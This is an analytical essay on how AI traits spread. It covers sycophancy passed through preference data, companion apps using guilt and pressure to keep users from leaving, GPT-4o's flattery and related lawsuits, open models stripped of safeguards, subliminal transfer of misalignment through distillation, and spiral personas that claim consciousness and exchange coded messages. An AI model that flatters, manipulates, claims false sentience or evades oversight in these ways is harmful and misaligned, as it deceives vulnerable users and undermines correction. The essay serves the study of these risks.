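Sycophancy can also spread without anyone rewarding it. In preference training, a new model learns from pairs of answers, often written by two existing models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the new model can become more sycophantic even if the preferred answers contain no blatant examples. In the data studied, about 6% of the preferred answers and about 6% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. The signal seems to be spread thinly over many examples, so deleting the flattering ones would not remove it.

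### When users try to leave

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn more if people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user and chatted briefly with the app's characters, then the researchers sent a farewell.

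Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, though one exception doesn't prove that the business model makes the difference. We also can't tell from the audit whether the other companies designed these replies, or whether the models learned them from training data or the personalities of particular characters.

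The researchers next tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The AI answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the average results from both studies.

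| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

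All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were having fun. In a sample of those who sent another message after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The hint held people longest but did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. Under the trade-off hypothesis, it would have driven the most people away. Pleading and restraint did put people off, so a company that measured how long each tactic held people and how many it drove away would probably drop those two and keep the hint. Selection would then remove only the kinds of manipulation that users resent.

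The neutral reply in the second study was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), so it may have put some people off too. An extra minute and a half is not a serious harm by itself, and it is little evidence of loyalty. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, despite very long sessions.

### The case of GPT-4o

The case of GPT-4o covers a longer period. OpenAI released a more flattering version, withdrew it, later removed the whole model, brought it back and finally retired it. The model also produced many of the personas that users passed on to others.

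There were warning signs before the April 2025 update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to a summary of the investigation by The Decoder, a technology news site, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company.

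Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only part of what went wrong in April. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including changes to ChatGPT's memory. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which also draws on the investigation, the A/B test that outweighed staff concerns had shown that users kept coming back.

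The reason for the withdrawal is less clear. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Two days is too short for flattery to ruin many friendships or for disappointed users to gradually leave. The company seems to have acted because the flattery was obvious and embarrassing, and because it expected harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

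In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without notice. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions.

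OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 12 August it was available to all paying users. Altman also admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

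Loyal users therefore saved a model that its maker considered worse in most respects, though not necessarily because they wanted to be misled. OpenAI (2026) later said that these users liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas. Some may just have been used to GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026, giving as its reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since most people could not use it without paying, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still a lot of people. By then OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*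 (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the retirement to these concerns. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither harm nor lawsuits, so low use is the better-supported explanation, though the lawsuits may have made the decision easier.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI said that feedback from the model's fans had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The qualities that people missed had passed to GPT-4o's successors, as one would expect if selection acts on lineages rather than single models.

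### Can a company keep the warmth and drop the flattery?

Whether this inheritance is harmful depends on whether sycophancy tends to come with warmth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. Developers increasingly use a language model to grade answers during training, and they must tell it what to reward. The researchers asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position.

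Researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model agree inappropriately with users. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model to favour it and another to favour its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first copy agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, with an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the second. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at six percentage points. Among randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The link between kindness and flattery therefore seems to depend partly on how developers define kindness in their instructions, which they could write differently.

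Results from some recent models suggest that developers can largely control inappropriate agreement. Without user profiles, the 14 models in the study agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with some Claude models close to zero. The questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all had successors by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

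Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by Willison in May 2026, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate rose to 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It is hard to prove a chatbot wrong on these subjects, and users usually give it only one side of a quarrel.

### Bad press and lawsuits

Retraining removes a trait only if the company wants to remove it. Public criticism can add pressure, but not always in the same direction. In April 2025, critics attacked ChatGPT for flattering people too much, and in August they attacked its new model for being too cold. A company that follows the loudest complaints may end up with a chatbot that still flatters users, but not enough to be ridiculed for it.

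According to The Decoder, the New York Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The people affected are also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so even if the chatbot caused every crisis, losing them would have no visible effect on return rates, and only someone who looked for the harm directly would find it.

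Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that its usage figures don't show. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

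The states sued eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the case could not affect how long the model stayed there. It could still discourage harmful traits in later models if OpenAI and its rivals expect to pay for similar harms. This has no equivalent in viruses, because it depends on people fearing future costs. It is also likely to work better against a suicide that a family can document than against thousands of friendships that end a little sooner than they might have.

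### Accuracy, reliability and staying for years

Many users want a chatbot to be right more than they want it to be nice. Someone who asks for working code finds out quickly if it fails, and praise doesn't make up for that. The OpenRouter data described earlier fit this, since the users who stayed with a new model longest seem to have been those whose hard problem it was the first to solve. Most ChatGPT users had also moved to GPT-5.2 by early 2026, although it's hard to know how many chose it for its quality and how many just used what OpenAI offered.

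Businesses have even stronger reasons to reward reliability. A firm that uses AI to process invoices can check the results against its bank records, and it loses money when the results are wrong. But the buyer doesn't always suffer from a system's mistakes. A company might choose a customer service chatbot because it ends complaints quickly, even if some customers leave with the wrong answer. As in the arithmetic market, accuracy spreads when errors hurt the seller.

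The same person may reward different traits in different situations. A programmer might insist on accuracy at work but prefer a chatbot that takes their side when they ask about an argument at home. If one model serves both purposes, selection could favour a system that is accurate about code but tells users what they want to hear about personal disputes.

The greatest uncertainty is about what keeps people using a chatbot for years. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one interaction, and De Freitas and colleagues measured minutes of use. Suppose that a flattering chatbot keeps 80% of its users each month for three months, then only 60% a month as its bad advice starts to harm them, while an honest one keeps a steady 75%. After three months, the flattering chatbot still has 51% of its original users and the honest one has 42%, so a company that ran a three-month test would choose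 the flattering one. After six months, however, the flattering chatbot has 11% and the honest one has 18%.

These numbers are invented, and the flattering chatbot might well stay ahead. To find out, a company could randomly assign new users to more and less flattering versions and follow them for a year. It would also need to ask how their lives were going, because otherwise someone who was happy with the chatbot but had stopped speaking to a brother would count as a success.

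## Traits that survive copying and fine-tuning in open models

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it controlled the model. Developers of open-weight models give up that control, because anyone can download the weights, change them and publish the result. Public records show which open models were derived from which, so researchers can check which traits a model's descendants inherit.

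### Traits and mutations on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from tags where people name the model they started from, and treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The main traits they studied were the licence (the terms on which others may use the model), the languages the model supports and the task it performs, such as generating text. They also measured the length of the model card, a page of documentation that about two-thirds of the models have.

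They counted any difference between a parent and its child as a mutation. A model can support several languages, so a mutation can be partial:

mutation rate = 1 − (traits that both models have) / (traits that either model has)

For example, if the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, the rate is 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the task differed in 23%.

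Most of these changes went in consistent directions. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licences that matched 84% of licence changes, whereas random changes would match about half. Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, tended to give way to permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which may sometimes have breached the parent model's terms. Derived models listed fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their model cards were about half as long, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them.

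A model's label can change even if its behaviour stays the same. For example, someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English emails may list only English, even though the model may still answer well in French.

### Fast change without selection

Such consistent changes can make siblings more like each other than like their parent, as Laufer and colleagues found. Suppose 60% of a model's children change its licence, so a child matches its parent 40% of the time. If every child that changes picks a different licence, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which happens 16% of the time. If they all switch to the MIT licence, siblings match 52% of the time, because two that changed also match. Random mutation is more like the first case, and fine-tuning is more like the second.

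Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to pressure from the market and from developers' habits. This is plausible, but such pressure isn't necessarily selection. If every model had exactly one child, and 15% of the children switched to a permissive licence, permissive licences would spread even though no model had more descendants than any other. In the Price equation, the whole change would come from *T*, the difference between parents and offspring, and none from the covariance, which measures selection.

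Model cards may be getting shorter because fine-tuning software writes them, rather than because developers prefer to build on poorly documented models, so the trend is probably not a result of selection. To detect selection, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models and see whether those with a particular trait have more descendants.

### Which base models have the most descendants

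Alibaba's Qwen models have the most descendants, but estimates of how many vary widely. Hugging Face (2026) gave two figures in March and published another in August, which Constellation Research quotes. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure, which is the highest.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivatives of Qwen models | Over 113,000 |
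| Hugging Face, March 2026 | All models tagged with Qwen | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Derivatives in the Qwen "ecosystem" | Over 300,000 |

In the August count, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's had about 58,000.

Qwen's lead is recent. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted new derivatives each month, excluding copies only converted to another format and models with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

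Qwen's success has several likely causes. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of the August report, lists frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Lambert and Brand also cite the models' quality. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024, and a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption if developers pick the best model available.

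Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. Size clearly matters, since six small Qwen models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of six other leading developers combined. The effect of the licence is harder to assess. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's earlier success partly to its permissive licence, but Laufer and colleagues class the Llama licences as restrictive.

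Popularity can also reinforce itself because, as Rai describes, more developers build more derivatives, which attract more users. A lead gained through good timing could therefore continue after that advantage is gone. But Llama's lead did not last, and according to Hugging Face, developers' engagement with a new open model lasts only about six weeks on average. Qwen has probably kept its lead partly by releasing new models often.

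Developers who build on Qwen also copy the traits they didn't choose it for. If a base model tends to flatter users or make a particular kind of mistake, many thousands of models derived from it may do the same unless fine-tuning removes the tendency.

### Models without safeguards

Developers usually train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have modified many open models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

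*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or at most 1.7%. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. For January 2024 to March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The two studies used different searches, so the difference between their totals is a poor measure of growth.

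These download figures don't establish that models without safeguards spread unusually well. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each in the first study, while about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200, but this compares an average with a median. The tenth most downloaded model without safeguards had about 2.6 million downloads, so a few popular models can account for much of the average, and typical ones may have very few downloads.

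The number of copies doesn't settle the question either. Compressed copies made up about two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs identified. Conversions to one popular compressed format made up about 19% of Qwen derivatives, according to figures in The AI Wire. The difference could mean that people are especially keen to run models without safeguards on their own computers. It could also arise because 10a Labs counted several formats, and because ordinary derivatives include many experiments that nobody else has any reason to run. A fair test would compare models with and without safeguards that have the same parent, size and release date.

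A few people also strongly influence which models get copied. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them mostly converts ordinary models. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, compared with an average of 2.4. This could reflect the quality of that producer's models, their fame or the habits of the few people who do the copying.

The supply of models with their safeguards removed has grown partly because removing them became easier. People published about 89 original models of this kind a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. In evolutionary terms, the mutation became more frequent, which doesn't show that models with it survive better. The number of applications using these models had already begun to rise in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications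 it found as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

The trade-off hypothesis gives little reason to expect these models to become less harmful. A fraud victim cannot control whether the fraudster keeps using a model, so the harm limits the model's spread only if a platform or the police intervene. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place. Copies can disappear too, and one account that held 936 of them is no longer on Hugging Face.

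Deleting every copy of the models without safeguards would not remove the trait for long, because people keep making new ones from ordinary models. A cultural attractor can similarly return after every copy of an idea has gone. At least 1,055 accounts had produced such models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one.

### Inheritance through outputs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it uses the other's weights. But developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. This can produce smaller, cheaper models with some of the teacher's abilities, but it can also pass on traits the developer didn't want.

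A student model can pick up an unwanted trait from a teacher model's answers even after every visible sign of the trait has been removed from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, first released in 2025. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer "subliminal learning".

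The researchers found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misbehave in other ways too. This teacher model then wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

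When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model showed no increased preference, which suggests the students were not reading a hidden message in the data. The effect also generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that a small training step changes the teacher's weights by *d*. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by approximately *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student then takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by approximately

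*s* = *η J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the same general direction as the teacher, we can take the dot product of the two changes:

*d* · *s* = *η* |*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. This holds whatever the input is about, which is why training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. But the argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

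### How reliable is subliminal learning?

Later tests confirm that subliminal learning exists but show that its strength varies by model and trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested three open models. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students became less likely to name some animals, including elephants and dogs, after training on numbers from teachers told to love them.

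In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also sensitive to context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

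In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights, so it isn't only a result of LoRA. Their models were much smaller, which may explain the disagreement. They also found that the teacher and student don't need to share a base model. The table shows how often students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. For those students, it also shows the median increase in the probability of naming that animal. The first figure would rarely exceed about 4% by chance.

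| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

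Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually much weaker than between models that share a base. This makes it more important how many developers build on the same few models, because a student is then more likely to share a base with its teacher. Belonging to the same family may not be enough, because models of different sizes do not share starting weights. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 460 released models.

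Filtering may be even less effective with ordinary text than with numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing. The student may not need to see the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, scored by another model, still picked up a hidden trait of that model through the scores. Developers who use one model to grade another could pass on traits in the same way.

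The most important question for evolution is whether such traits last for many generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that research on subliminal learning has focused on a single round of distillation. If each round passed on half of a trait's strength, only about 3% would remain after five rounds, unless something restored it. A trait that made developers more likely to choose a model as a teacher might last longer, because they would keep choosing the models in which it was strongest.

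### What the records miss

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files. Automated tests may request the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people. Hugging Face also doesn't record copies that people pass on privately or get from other platforms.

Download counts can be a misleading measure of use. Qwen led in downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, with 31% of the text processed. That figure is also biased, because OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models each month, which undercounts families with many moderately popular models. Downloads also favour old models that existing software still depends on. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026.

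The family trees are incomplete too. They leave out parents that developers didn't name, models that companies fine-tuned for their own use, and versions that developers tried but never published. Leaving out the unpublished versions makes selection harder to study because they include many of the versions that were selected against.

None of these records measures harm. A download by a criminal who wants help writing fraudulent emails counts the same as one by a doctor who wants help summarising notes. Researchers could learn more by giving parent models and their descendants the same tests of honesty, flattery and willingness to help with crimes. They could then see which of these traits survive fine-tuning, and whether models with them have more descendants.

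## AI personas that users pass on

People can spread an AI persona without copying a model, because text alone can bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. In 2025, many ChatGPT users began posting on behalf of characters that claimed to be conscious, and some tried to pass these characters on. A persona can become common through contagion, with users copying it from one another, or because a popular model keeps producing it afresh. It's often unclear from public posts which has happened.

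### What Lopez found

Lopez searched by hand, mainly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that psychosis was the exception and that a more common pattern involved "spiral personas", AI characters that claim a kind of self-awareness and write in mystical terms about "the Spiral", a symbol of consciousness, growth and unity among AIs.

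There were almost no such cases before January 2025. A few appeared over the next months, then many at the start of April, when GPT-4o users reported that their AI had "awakened". Lopez mainly blames an update to ChatGPT on 27 March. The rise began shortly before ChatGPT gained memory of past chats on 10 April and well before the especially flattering version of late April, so neither could have started it, although users said memory contributed. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, gives a similar timeline but thinks memory and flattery were the likely causes.

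In a typical case, the user introduced the persona on Reddit in May, and posts about it gradually replaced those about the user's earlier interests. A project followed in June, and by July the chatbot was writing almost everything the account posted. Lopez ordered the stages this way partly for clarity, and real cases varied a good deal. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts. An OpenAI employee said that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o".

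That remark appears in *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote for the nonprofit CivAI in March 2026. According to the follow-up, about 30% of cases led to a project. Some users published short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved a description of their own persona so that it could continue on another model. Users also founded forums and wrote manifestos, many of which were explicitly meant to end up in future models' training data. Some copied messages between two personas so that they could converse. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, but users moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude.

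### Cases without a denominator

Lopez found these people because they posted about their personas. The search missed anyone who read a persona's manifesto and ignored it, and anyone who kept a persona private, so it would rarely have found a quiet and pleasant relationship with one. We therefore can't tell how often exposure leads to a new case, or how often a persona harms its user. Lopez judged most of the cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but also found some that seemed to do no harm and at least one that seemed to have prevented a suicide.

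The same problem affects the apparent risk factors, which include heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Lopez did not compare the affected users with other people who post about AI. If 40% of the affected users were interested in mysticism, for example, that would suggest a risk factor only if the figure were lower in the comparison group.

The total number of cases is also uncertain. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Discord and three other platforms. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million that year, which would mean roughly one public case for every 19,000 daily users.

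*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the private chat records of people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and finds many of the same themes, including AI sentience and "emergence". The blogger extrasmall0 reports in *The Spiral* that the records contain 391,562 messages from 19 people, and that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The records show harmful conversations more fully than Reddit posts can, but they can't show how common such harm is, because the researchers chose people who had reported it.

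### Copied or produced afresh?

If personas spread like an infection, most new cases should come from earlier ones. The evidence on this is mixed. In the few transcripts that Lopez found for the original post, users had often started with a text they had come across. But according to the CivAI follow-up, the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously.

Suppose 1,000 new cases appear every month, 900 directly from GPT-4o and 100 from people copying another user's text. Each case then leads to only about 0.1 new ones, so the personas would mostly disappear if GPT-4o stopped producing them. Many animal viruses that infect people behave the same way.

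The real number is unknown, but there are signs that it was low. Brinsa (2026) summarises, in *A Religion With No Church*, a report by the technology news site The Verge that found many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Lopez also notes that ordinary forums quickly shut down the posts, which was often why users founded their own forums.

There is better evidence that models tend towards these themes on their own. TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, months before the personas became common. Anthropic had also found that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spirituality and consciousness, and one exchange quoted by CivAI included spirals. Several users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they had arrived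 at the same ideas separately.

A commenter on Lopez's post therefore compared the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits very little information, since the other proteins could already misfold in that way. Likewise, a shared text might only trigger something the model could already do. The persona would then be more like a cultural attractor than a copied text.

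The pseudonymous blogger Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, adds that different companies' models learn from largely the same text, which for newer models includes the posts about spiral personas. Similarity between two personas is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other. It is also weak evidence for what their messages claim about consciousness, which was Nyx's main concern.

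Some details do seem to be passed on. One person who had recovered from months in an altered mental state told Lopez that the same character reappeared on several companies' models, although models that reason before answering tended to drop it. A persona's name and history might therefore come from the copied text, and the spirals and talk of awakening from the model.

Lopez and Douglas both suggest removing writing about the Spiral from training data. If Gemma could produce these themes without having been trained on any of the 2025 posts, removing the posts would at best make the themes less common.

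### Four routes and four levels of harm

Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* examines what would follow if personas were symptoms of a parasitic pattern of text, as a cough is a symptom of a cold. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it did harm. A persona that appeared to suffer might even help the pattern spread, because people would want to rescue it. Douglas concludes that we can't judge how dangerous a pattern is by how nice its persona seems.

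Douglas applies the trade-off hypothesis to four routes, and expects each to tolerate a different amount of harm to users.

| Route | How the pattern persists or spreads | Harm it can tolerate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationships | A user keeps returning to the same persona | Little | The user must stay well enough to continue |
| Public evangelism | A user posts about the persona and recruits others | More | The user only has to function long enough to post |
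| Training data | Later models learn from text about the persona | Most | The user no longer matters once the text is online |
| AI to AI | Models pass the pattern to one another | No limit set by selection | People play no part in the copying |

The biology behind this is less settled than it looks in the table. Pathogens that survive long outside their hosts, which Douglas compares to patterns in training data, are not consistently more harmful than others. A lasting relationship with a user also doesn't by itself spread a persona. If someone talks to a persona every day for a year but never mentions it to anyone, it has not reached another person. Selection could make such personas gentler without making them more common.

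Douglas also assumes that a pattern can't spread well by every route, so different strains will specialise. A virus that survives well in dry air may grow more slowly as a result, but it is hard to see an equivalent trade-off for text. The same user can chat with a persona and post its manifesto on the same day.

### The predictions in late 2026

Douglas published four predictions in February 2026 and explained what would count against them. No one seems to have published a follow-up scoring them by early December, so the only evidence comes from reports written for other purposes.

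Douglas expected that within a year or so, different strains would suit different routes and audiences. Some might maintain long relationships while others spread quickly and died out, and some might appeal to people with no interest in mysticism. Personas that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Individual personas using several routes at once would count against the comparison with parasites.

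Both results currently go against the prediction. In August 2026, TechRepublic still described a single phenomenon, with similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. Lopez found that users often combined several kinds of project, so mixed routes were normal from the start. However, nobody has looked for strains systematically. Douglas also warned that strains would take longer to appear if few people were involved, and the number seems to have fallen.

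Features that help a persona spread should last, including the wish to continue existing, calls for AI rights, close pairings with users and efforts to recruit others. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to replace. Both the useful features and the spirals were still present in the 2026 reports.

This might mean that spirals help the pattern spread, a possibility that Douglas allowed for. It might also result from how people look for cases, since anyone who searches for spirals would miss a related strain that has switched to promises of quick riches. Many of the accounts are also the same ones as in 2025, so their style may be unchanged only because their owners haven't changed their minds.

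**Evasion of countermeasures.** If companies trained models against these personas or blocked them, Douglas expected subtler versions to appear within months. Lopez had already found users' chatbots exchanging coded messages in 2025, but before any known effort to suppress spiral personas, so the messages can't have been a response to one.

OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT in ways that might affect these personas. According to TechRepublic, a May 2026 update gives the system summaries of earlier safety-relevant conversations so that it can detect risks that build up slowly. No published evidence shows that personas have evolved to evade this, but successful evasion would be hard to detect, so the prediction remains untested.

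Douglas was least sure of the last prediction, that very mild and very harmful cases would both persist while moderately harmful ones became rarer. Strains that need people to copy them would become milder, while those that can spread without this help could become more harmful.

Testing this would require a representative sample of users and a measure of how each was doing. Existing reports could show a split even if none existed, because people with severe problems end up in the news or in studies of harm, and contented users may say so in a survey, but someone whose persona has made life slightly worse has little reason to report it.

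### Is it parasitism?

Some readers objected that users spread the personas willingly. One commenter on Lopez's post imagined describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in. That description would leave out that Christians spread the Bible mainly because they believe it. Users who think they have met a conscious being in distress might likewise post its manifesto out of kindness.

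Lopez replied that willingness makes no difference, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. That is a fair defence of the word "parasite", but the commenter's second point is harder to answer. To predict which patterns will spread, we need to know why people choose to pass them on, and their reasons probably involve their beliefs. Accounts of recovery support this. According to Lopez, users most often gave up a persona after catching it in a lie too blatant to ignore. In one case quoted by CivAI, a user stopped believing after six months because responses from a newer Claude model cast doubt on ChatGPT's claims.

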